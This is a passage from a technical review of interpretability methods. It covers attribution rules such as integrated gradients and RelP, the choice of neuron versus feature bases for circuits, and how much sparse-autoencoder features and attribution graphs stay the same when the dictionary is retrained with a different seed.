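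Aumann-Shapley prices do satisfy a different kind of monotonicity. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, argues that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its price shouldn't rise, because otherwise managers would have a reason to avoid becoming more efficient. Young shows that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only symmetric method that meets this condition. For circuits, this suggests that with the same reference and activations, a unit whose gradient is larger everywhere in one network than in another gets at least as high a score per unit of activation. Comparing prompts calls for more caution, because a unit can have a lower score on one prompt than on another even when its activation is higher there.

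### Paths from a generative model

Other researchers have replaced the straight line because it can pass through states that never occur in practice, such as a photograph at half its normal brightness. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat choosing a path and dividing credit along it as separate problems. For a fixed path, they prove that the path formula from the earlier section is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. This result relies on the strong assumption that a coordinate's score depends only on the small contributions that coordinate makes along the path.

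The method chooses the path using a generative model that gradually turns random noise into images. It uses the transformation from the noise distribution to the image distribution that has the lowest average squared speed. It runs the model backwards from an image to find its starting noise, then divides the credit along the path between the two.

In the ideal case, every image moves along a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a different reference for each image. The trained models come close to this, with paths only 2.3 per cent longer than straight lines on a set of small photographs and 1.1 per cent longer on a set of faces. When Zhang and colleagues compared a learned path with a straight line between the same end points, both identified the important pixels about equally well. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter more here than the shape of the path.

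A second round of training, which made the paths more direct, also made the scores more repeatable. The rank correlation between scores from models trained with different random seeds rose from 0.66 to 0.88. The evidence that the scores are more accurate is weaker. In a test that deleted the highest-scoring pixels of the small photographs, the paper's method averaged 0.456 and ordinary integrated gradients averaged 0.670, where lower is better. But the standard deviations were close to 1, and on the faces the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.184 and 0.188.

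Applying this method to a network's activations would make the reference depend on the basis, because squared speed depends on how we measure distance. Rotating the activations leaves distances unchanged, but stretching one coordinate changes them, so the least-squares route could start from a different noise vector. Integrated gradients would still give consistent scores for each starting point, but researchers using different coordinates could be explaining changes from different starting points.

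## Does a trained network single out one basis?

Integrated gradients lets researchers translate scores from one basis to another, but they still have to choose which one to report. The network might provide a reason to choose a particular basis, either because its architecture treats some directions differently from the rest or because training has arranged the computation along them.

### The argument from architecture

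An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1) and the nonlinearity is ReLU, so their activations are (1, 0). Along axes rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise, the same inputs have the coordinates (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No later rotation can turn (0, 0) into (1, 0), so a network that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would compute a different function. So, apart from special cases, an engineer can reorder and rescale a layer's neurons without changing the network's function, but can't mix them.

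In Llama-style models, where each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, the rescaling factor can be negative. Flipping the sign of one of these numbers and of the neuron's output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Whether a given activation is positive or negative is therefore a convention, although a neuron's positive and negative activations still push the layer's output in opposite directions.

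The model adds the MLP's output to the residual stream without any similar step. An engineer can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output if they adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it. Normalisation doesn't prevent this in Llama models, because it divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation preserves. The coordinates of an MLP output, an attention output or the residual stream therefore have no special role in the architecture.

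This argument shows that neurons are special, but not that they are meaningful, since training could still spread every concept over hundreds of them. Training can also favour directions that the architecture doesn't. In a LessWrong post, Caples notes that the coordinates of the residual stream differ widely in scale, although there is no theoretical reason to expect this. Anthropic had earlier ruled out several causes and hypothesized that the Adam optimizer is responsible. Adam scales the update to each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its results can depend on the axes.

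### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether the privileged basis gives smaller circuits. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of sentences from Marks and colleagues. In each sentence, the model must choose a verb that agrees with the subject. The simplest sentences start with phrases like "The parents", while others have a relative clause or a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse.

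For each set, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and kept those with the highest scores. They then replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured faithfulness and circuit completeness on 40 new pairs. The metric was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The units were MLP neurons, coordinates of three kinds of vector (MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream), or features of sparse autoencoders trained on those vectors. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

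With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The ratio was about the same in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Suppose a neuron writes the vector (½, ½, ½, ½), and a later unit reads the same direction. The neuron's total effect is 1, and a circuit needs only that neuron to account for it. If we score the output coordinates instead, each gets ¼, and the circuit needs all four. An MLP output in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, but the neurons in a layer share them, so a circuit of coordinates can be much less than 4,096 times as large as a circuit of neurons.

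The scores fit this explanation. Neuron scores had a wider spread and more outliers than those of the other coordinates, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect. The highest-scoring neurons also came from many layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

This comparison changes more than the basis, because each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neurons are therefore in effect a dictionary for the MLP output, with no reconstruction error and 3.5 directions per dimension, compared with eight for the sparse autoencoders. Comparing neurons with autoencoder features thus means comparing two dictionaries for the same vectors, one that the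 model learned for its own computation and one that researchers trained afterwards.

### RelP

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, the rule that Jafari and colleagues also developed. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with simpler ones when computing gradients, but leaves the model's output unchanged.

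| Step | What RelP holds fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The attention pattern | The value vectors |
| Normalisation | The number that divides the vector | The vector |
| SiLU, x · s(x) | s(x) | x |
| Product of two numbers | Nothing, but RelP halves the gradient | Both numbers |

SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs, outputs x · s(x), where s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds s(x) fixed and uses it as the slope. This is SiLU's average slope between 0 and x, which integrated gradients would also use for this step alone with a reference of zero. For example, SiLU turns −2 into about −0.24. The ordinary gradient at −2 is about −0.09, so multiplying it by the change of −2 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP multiplies the same change by s(−2), which is about 0.12, and gets the correct −0.24.

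Halving the gradient at a product prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's activation is SiLU(2) × 3, or about 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.3. With 0.88 held fixed, the 2 and the 3 each get a score equal to value times gradient, which is 5.3, so the scores add up to 10.6. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 2.65. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same split for a product of two numbers that both start at zero. Without the halving, credit would double every time it passed through an MLP of this kind.

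Arora and colleagues prove that RelP has the adding-up property, but the proof assumes a reference of zero. Their main experiment compares pairs of sentences, where the property can fail. If both factors of a product rise from 1 to 2, the product rises by 3, from 1 to 4, but the halved gradients at the end point give scores that add up to 2. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, RelP also depends on how the network's function is divided into steps, so it doesn't satisfy implementation invariance.

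Despite these theoretical weaknesses, RelP found much better neuron circuits. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten. RelP helped only slightly for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs and didn't help for those trained on the residual stream.

The claim that neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features therefore depends on the attribution rule as well as the basis. With integrated gradients alone, autoencoder features would have appeared to give smaller circuits. But the rule only ranks the units, and the ablation test runs on the original model, so a circuit of 200 neurons that passes the test proves that a circuit of that size exists. We don't know the size of the smallest circuit in either set of units, and a better ranking might find smaller autoencoder circuits too. The comparison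 also favored the autoencoders in one respect, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit.

The choice of rule matters less for larger units. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and the best version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, while the best version of integrated gradients had an error of 0.10.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the edges with the smallest weights. They needed about 100,000 edges (roughly 100 per neuron) for a faithfulness above 80 per cent, so the graph was too large to read directly.

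They also traced how their model answers the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had studied in another model using cross-layer transcoders. After excluding 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits, they found 257 whose scores passed the threshold. They picked 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched Anthropic's. Finding the same steps in a different model with different units is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257.

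### Transcoders and neurons

Researchers turned to transcoders because autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of these features can become too large to study. A transcoder avoids those intermediate nonlinearities.

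Ameisen and colleagues compared three ways to replace the MLPs in their 18-layer model: a cross-layer transcoder, a separate transcoder for each layer, and the model's own neurons with activations below a threshold zeroed. They measured how often each version predicted the same next token as the original model. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, and both improved with more features. The neuron version needed a threshold because keeping all the neurons would give a 100 per cent match by definition. The researchers marked the threshold at which the remaining neuron activations were about as interpretable as the transcoder features.

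Arora and colleagues object that this is not the most relevant comparison. The obvious alternative is to build an attribution graph from all the neurons and prune it by attribution, but Ameisen and colleagues don't report that experiment. The objection is a good one because a neuron with a small activation can have a large effect if its output weights are large. Still, Ameisen and colleagues say that their method can use neurons instead of transcoder features and give useful insights. They prefer cross-layer transcoders because they find the resulting circuits simpler and easier to interpret, and they think this justifies the extra training.

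### Neuron studies in autumn 2026

Several studies in late 2026 revived the idea that neurons are understandable. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

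Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes, and warns against treating them as precise. One neuron Cammarata describes first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the final neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see a single idea that had grown.

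Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this problem by studying what a neuron writes instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the same token, "John", in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these triggers look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

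In another experiment, neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. We would expect this if the layers share one set of directions in the residual stream, but sharing directions doesn't make the stream's individual coordinates meaningful.

The distinction between reading and writing matters for circuits because an edge weight depends on both. A neuron with a clear output and several kinds of trigger can have outgoing edges that are easy to interpret and incoming edges that are hard to interpret. Facts posed a further difficulty because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

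Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which let a second model predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage or on random text. They still found some polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

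*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The table gives the number of neurons needed per token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
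|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion parameters | 14,000, 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when the analysis includes an expert that is active on every token, which they had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent. As with the transcoder comparison, both studies rank neurons by the size of their activations, so the models might need fewer neurons if the ranking took output weights into account.

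These numbers don't contradict the 200-neuron circuits, because the two results come from different tests. Arora and colleagues only required the circuit to reproduce the model's preference between two verb forms, and they replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, which preserves whatever the sentences have in common. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to keep predicting ordinary text almost as well as before. How sparse a basis looks therefore depends on the metric and the reference values given to the other neurons, as well as on the network.

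### The Local Interaction Basis

A basis can also come from what the network computes instead of where its nonlinearities act. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions but that the features may point in any direction. Their method starts at the last layer, where it only centres the activations and finds their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It then works backwards. At each earlier layer, it takes the following steps:

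1. Subtract the average activation over a dataset and find the principal components.
2. Drop components with almost no variation, and rescale the others so that they all vary equally.
3. For every input in the dataset, compute the derivative of each feature in the next layer with respect to each of these coordinates. Stack the resulting matrices into one tall matrix.
4. Rotate the coordinates to the tall matrix's right singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by the strength of their effects on the next layer.
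5. Drop directions with almost no effect, and rescale the others in proportion to their effects.

For example, suppose x and y are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the next layer's features are x + 2y and x/2 − y. Both coordinates affect both features, so there are four edges. After the second step, the coordinates are p = x/2 and q = y, and the features become 2p + 2q and p − q. The singular vectors point along p + q and p − q. Each feature depends on only one of these, so two edges remain.

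The rescaling in the second step also removes most of the dependence on how the network is written. Mixing a layer's coordinates with an invertible matrix and compensating in the next layer generally changes the principal components. But after rescaling, the original and transformed networks differ only by a rotation, and the fourth step finds the same directions in both. The result still depends on the dataset.

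Bushnaq and colleagues scored the edges with integrated gradients, partly because its scores are consistent in every basis. They then removed as many of the edges with the smallest scores as they could while keeping performance fixed. On a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, their basis needed fewer edges than principal components did. On a small transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), their method isolated directions that affect the output better than principal components did, but these directions were about as hard to interpret. On GPT-2 small and a smaller language model, their basis sometimes needed fewer edges, but the interactions remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

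The method's failure on language models is some evidence against the assumption that there are no more features than dimensions, but the method may instead have failed because it missed a suitable basis. The singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for a single input. However, different inputs can favour different directions, and Bushnaq and colleagues haven't proved that the tall matrix gives the best compromise between them.

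### Is sparsity evidence for a basis?

Sparsity can sometimes identify a basis. Suppose every activation lies on one of two axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, 2). One coordinate is then always zero, whereas both are nonzero along any other pair of perpendicular axes. If the activations instead form a round cloud, every rotation gives equally sparse coordinates, so sparsity cannot identify a basis.

Even in the first case, sparsity is a property of the activations and not necessarily of the computation. If the next layer uses only x + y, the sparse axes give two units with the same role, though one direction would be enough to describe what the network does. The Local Interaction Basis would drop x − y because it has no effect. The sparsity could therefore reflect the data, much as the pure waves in Kechris and colleagues' experiment favoured a frequency basis.

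How researchers obtained the basis also matters. Autoencoder training rewards sparsity, so sparse features are unsurprising. Nobody selected the neurons to make circuits small, so a small neuron circuit is better evidence that the network singles out that basis. The contrast between neurons and MLP output coordinates, whose axes are arbitrary, also suggests that the nonlinearity makes a difference.

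Arora and colleagues found that neurons and autoencoder features give circuits of about the same size, so sparsity can't determine which set of units is correct. Their other reasons for preferring neurons are more persuasive. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, and researchers can follow them throughout training without fitting a new dictionary at every stage.

The strongest reason for caution is that researchers can make a dictionary sparser in ways that make it worse. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one feature for each training input. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the dictionary would have memorised the data without finding any reusable part of the computation. In a milder form of this, called *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones.

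### Pieces of the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address feature splitting by changing the unit. Instead of dividing activations into directions, they divide each weight matrix W into *subcomponents*, each the product of a column u and a row vᵀ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is the small remainder. Given an input x, a subcomponent reads the number v · x and writes that multiple of u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method doesn't require features to be fewer than dimensions.

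A subcomponent specifies both what it reads and what it writes, so ablating it removes u(v · x) from the matrix's output, whatever the other subcomponents are. By contrast, the effect of ablating one coordinate of an activation depends on the other directions in the basis. Rewriting the input coordinates changes v but not u(v · x), so ablating the subcomponent still has the same effect. The training objective does depend partly on the coordinates, because one term penalises the size of Δ.

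A matrix still has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. To choose one, the method trains a second network to predict which subcomponents are necessary on each input, and rewards it for marking as few as possible. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output much. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

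This requirement rules out the kind of splitting that makes other dictionaries misleadingly sparse. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, and we describe it with three subcomponents that each read and write one direction, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. For the input (1, 0), the subcomponent at 0 degrees gives the correct output alone, but adding the one at 60 degrees changes the output to about (1.25, 0.43), and adding both of the others changes it to (1.5, 0). This decomposition fails the requirement because the subcomponents that seem unnecessary change the output. Two subcomponents at right angles meet the requirement, although most inputs then need both.

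Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. The number in use stayed about the same when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. Larger transcoders, by contrast, used more features. This is better evidence for a decomposition than sparsity alone, because the method did not split its units further when more were available.

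The method also provides units for attention, where no nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates of a query or key. Most subcomponents in the query and key matrices had weights in every head of their layer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some computations are spread over several heads and that single heads are not always the right units.

The decomposition is far from a complete account of even this small model. With all the subcomponents on and Δ removed, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the subcomponents that had any predicted importance switched on, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. In a harder test, a search for the most damaging combination produced a divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance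 to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how strict the test should be.

Transcoders trained in the usual way increased the model's loss more than parameter decomposition did for the same number of active units. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, parameter decomposition no longer consistently did better, though it outperformed the others on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

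## Do edge weights survive when the feature dictionary is retrained?

A model's neurons are the same in every analysis, but a feature dictionary is learned in a separate training run. That run starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce different features. An edge weight depends on the dictionaries at both ends of the edge, so retraining them can change an attribution graph even if the model, the prompt and the training data stay the same.

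### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 per cent.

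These figures probably overstate how many edges recur. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, and an edge can recur only if the features at both ends have counterparts. If each feature had a counterpart independently at these rates, only about 18 per cent of edges in the smaller model and 9 per cent in the larger one would meet that condition.

As more dictionaries were trained, the share of features unique to one dictionary fell only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia dictionary still appeared in no other. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur. *Feature Superposition in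 Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a feature whose writing direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features were *stable*, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Features look more stable here than in Paulo and Belrose's result, but this test doesn't compare reading directions, and the models and dictionary sizes also differ.

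Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings. The most important edges may therefore recur more often than we would expect from a simple count of features.

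The share of unstable features depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Most of these experiments used *TopK* autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active and set the rest to zero. An older design applies a ReLU and penalises the sum of the activations. With about 62 features active, an autoencoder of the older design had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active features.

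### When do the activations determine the dictionary?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local optima, so training can stop at different ones depending on its initial weights. But several dictionaries might also describe the activations equally well, in which case even perfect training wouldn't determine which one is learned.

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, d₀, d₆₀ and d₁₂₀, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Since d₆₀ = d₀ + d₁₂₀, we have

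d₀ + d₆₀ = 2d₀ + d₁₂₀

so the same activation has two descriptions that each use two features. The *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, tells us when this can't happen. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions with at most m features each. Otherwise, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only activations with a single active feature.

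That guarantee applies to describing an activation with a known dictionary. Finding the dictionary is harder. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a result for TopK autoencoders: if the sparsity is exact and the reconstruction error is zero, the features are unique apart from their order and scale. This would be reassuring for attribution graphs, since reordering features only relabels the edges, but trained autoencoders don't reach zero error. The ones Li trained to compare attribution graphs left between 11 and 16 per cent of the variance unexplained.

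Other theorems need conditions that are just as hard to check or satisfy. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary whose directions overlap little can have unique sparse descriptions, but whether trained autoencoders learn such dictionaries is poorly understood. The autoencoders' simple encoders may also fail to find the right sparse description even when the dictionary is known. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions a proof that autoencoders recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy that condition. Li's dictionaries have 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, where the limit is 1,024.

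Gerasimov and colleagues tested what happens when some features are crowded together. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Different runs still recovered the plane itself more consistently than chance would predict.

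Similarly, in GPT-2 the unstable features of one dictionary occupied nearly the same subspace as those of another, though the individual directions differed. This is weaker evidence than a shared plane would be, because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the dimension of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. Where a group of features does, its summed edge weight could survive retraining while the individual weights change, provided that the features outside the group stay the same.

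### Rebuilding one graph from another

Li tested whether one dictionary's graph contains the information in another's. The experiment used TopK autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, with at most 32 of the 16,384 features active at each token position. Six runs used different seeds.

To apply the transformation rule for edge weights, Li approximated each writing and reading direction in dictionary A with a combination of at most 32 directions in dictionary B. Li scored the translation by the share of the squared size of A's virtual weights that it reproduced. A perfect translation scores 1, and predicting zero for every weight scores 0. For comparison, Li paired each feature in A with at most one feature in B.

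| Part of A's graph to reproduce | Features of B available | One-to-one matching | Sparse recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | All | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Active features | All | Not reported | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active only | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The first row shows that the two graphs share much more than a search for matching edges would find. A randomly rotated version of B scored only 0.13, so the first row's score isn't just due to 32 directions being able to approximate almost anything. The second row's score is probably higher because stable features are active more often.

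But combining B's directions doesn't give a readable translation of A's edge weights. Only 20 per cent of A's writing directions at the earlier layer closely matched a single direction in B (a cosine of at least 0.9), and 29 per cent had no close match even with 32 of B's directions combined. At the later layer, 76 per cent of A's reading directions had no close match even with 32 combined. If both ends of an edge need 32 directions, one virtual weight in A becomes a weighted sum of 1,024 virtual weights in B.

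The third row is the most relevant to published graphs, which show only active features. When both dictionaries are restricted to active features, the translation score falls from 0.85 to 0.47, and recombination loses most of its advantage over one-to-one matching. Two runs that started from identical weights but saw the training data in a different order scored 0.51, so the random starting weights aren't the only cause of the low score.

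### Features just below the cutoff

The loss comes from features that are active in one dictionary but the features needed to reproduce them are inactive in the other. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the features with the k largest positive preactivations. A feature's *margin* is how far its preactivation is above or below the threshold for being active.

Suppose a dictionary has two features that read and write along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one can be active at a time. For the activation (1, 0.99), the preactivations are 1 and 0.99, so the first feature is active by a margin of 0.01. If another seed produces nearly the same dictionary but gives the second feature a preactivation of 1.01, only the second feature appears in its graph, and the two graphs share no edges at this layer.

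To test whether such near misses explain the loss, Li added inactive features back to B's graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73 per cent of the loss between seeds, whereas a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. This is strong evidence that the cutoff matters. But the nearest tenth is about 1,600 features, or 50 times the number of active ones, and a graph that included them all would be too large to read.

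When a feature has a close counterpart, the two are usually active at the same positions. When an active feature at the later layer had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the counterpart was active at the same position in 84 per cent of cases. When Li shuffled the positions, the figure was 8 per cent.

### Ablations move features across the cutoff

The cutoff also causes errors within a single dictionary. Suppose ablating an earlier feature changes the activation in the example from (1, 0.99) to (0.98, 0.99). An attribution graph predicts that the first feature will fall from 1 to 0.98 and the second will stay at 0, but the first falls to 0 and the second rises to 0.99.

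Such switches are common. Li tested five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When this happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in feature activations. Reducing a feature by only a tenth still changed which features were active in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

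Li's solution, the *margin graph*, applies the predicted change to every preactivation, including those of inactive features, and then selects the k largest of the updated values. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The new selection is crucial, because in a test that combined ablations with milder interventions, the error was 0.516 when every feature was compared with the old cutoff and 0.033 when the k largest were selected again.

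The margin graph does not always improve on the standard one. When Li ablated all 16 active features at once, it did slightly worse (0.670 compared with 0.631). A researcher who only wants the new feature activations can also rerun the part of the model that computes them. For 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, rerunning took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3.

A ReLU autoencoder has no such jumps, because a feature's activation is already close to zero when it switches off. Zeroing a feature still made some other feature switch on or off in 69 per cent of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. The standard graph's error was 0.075, and selecting again reduced it to 0.022. The comparison used only one pair of ReLU autoencoders, which also had different training. Li didn't repeat the translation between seeds with ReLU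 dictionaries, so it isn't known whether ReLU graphs would survive retraining better.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

The margin graph predicts which features will be active, but this didn't help it predict what the model would do. Li put each graph's predicted feature activations back into Pythia-70M, left the reconstruction error as it was before the intervention, and measured the model's preference between two verb forms. The table gives the average error in the predicted change over 4,893 interventions.

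| Feature activations put back into the model | Error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the true feature activations did worse than assuming no change, so more accurate predictions from the margin graph would not fix the problem. In the two-feature example, the active feature initially contributes (1, 0) and the reconstruction error contributes (0, 0.99). After the intervention, the features contribute (0, 0.99) and the error contributes (0.98, 0). Updating the features but keeping the old error gives an activation of (0, 1.98) instead of (0.98, 0.99). The standard graph gets the features wrong, but it lowers the first coordinate by 0.02, which gives exactly the right activation.

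In the public TopK autoencoders, the features that switched on or off typically contributed a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change in activation. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. Much of the switching therefore reflects a change in how the dictionary describes the activation rather than an equally large change in the model. Dictionaries trained from two seeds can likewise use different features to describe the same activation. But Li tested only one task and one pair of autoencoders, so the standard graph may not always predict outputs better.

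### Does an ablation carry over to another dictionary?

Researchers often ablate a feature to support a claim about its role in a circuit. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether ablating the matching feature in a retrained dictionary has the same effect. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, with ReLU autoencoders from five seeds in each setting.

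Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the resulting changes in the network's final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

| Network and layer | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
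| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the successes aren't due to chance. But pairs often failed even when their directions were similar. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both their reading and writing directions failed.

Two features can write in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

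1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their writing directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across the image patches, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations. With identical directions (c = 1), equal sizes (r = 1) and ρ = 0.8, the result is 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. This calculation predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It isn't infallible, because later layers can amplify a difference. One pair had a value of 0.178 at the layer but 0.451 at the output, and it failed again on new images.

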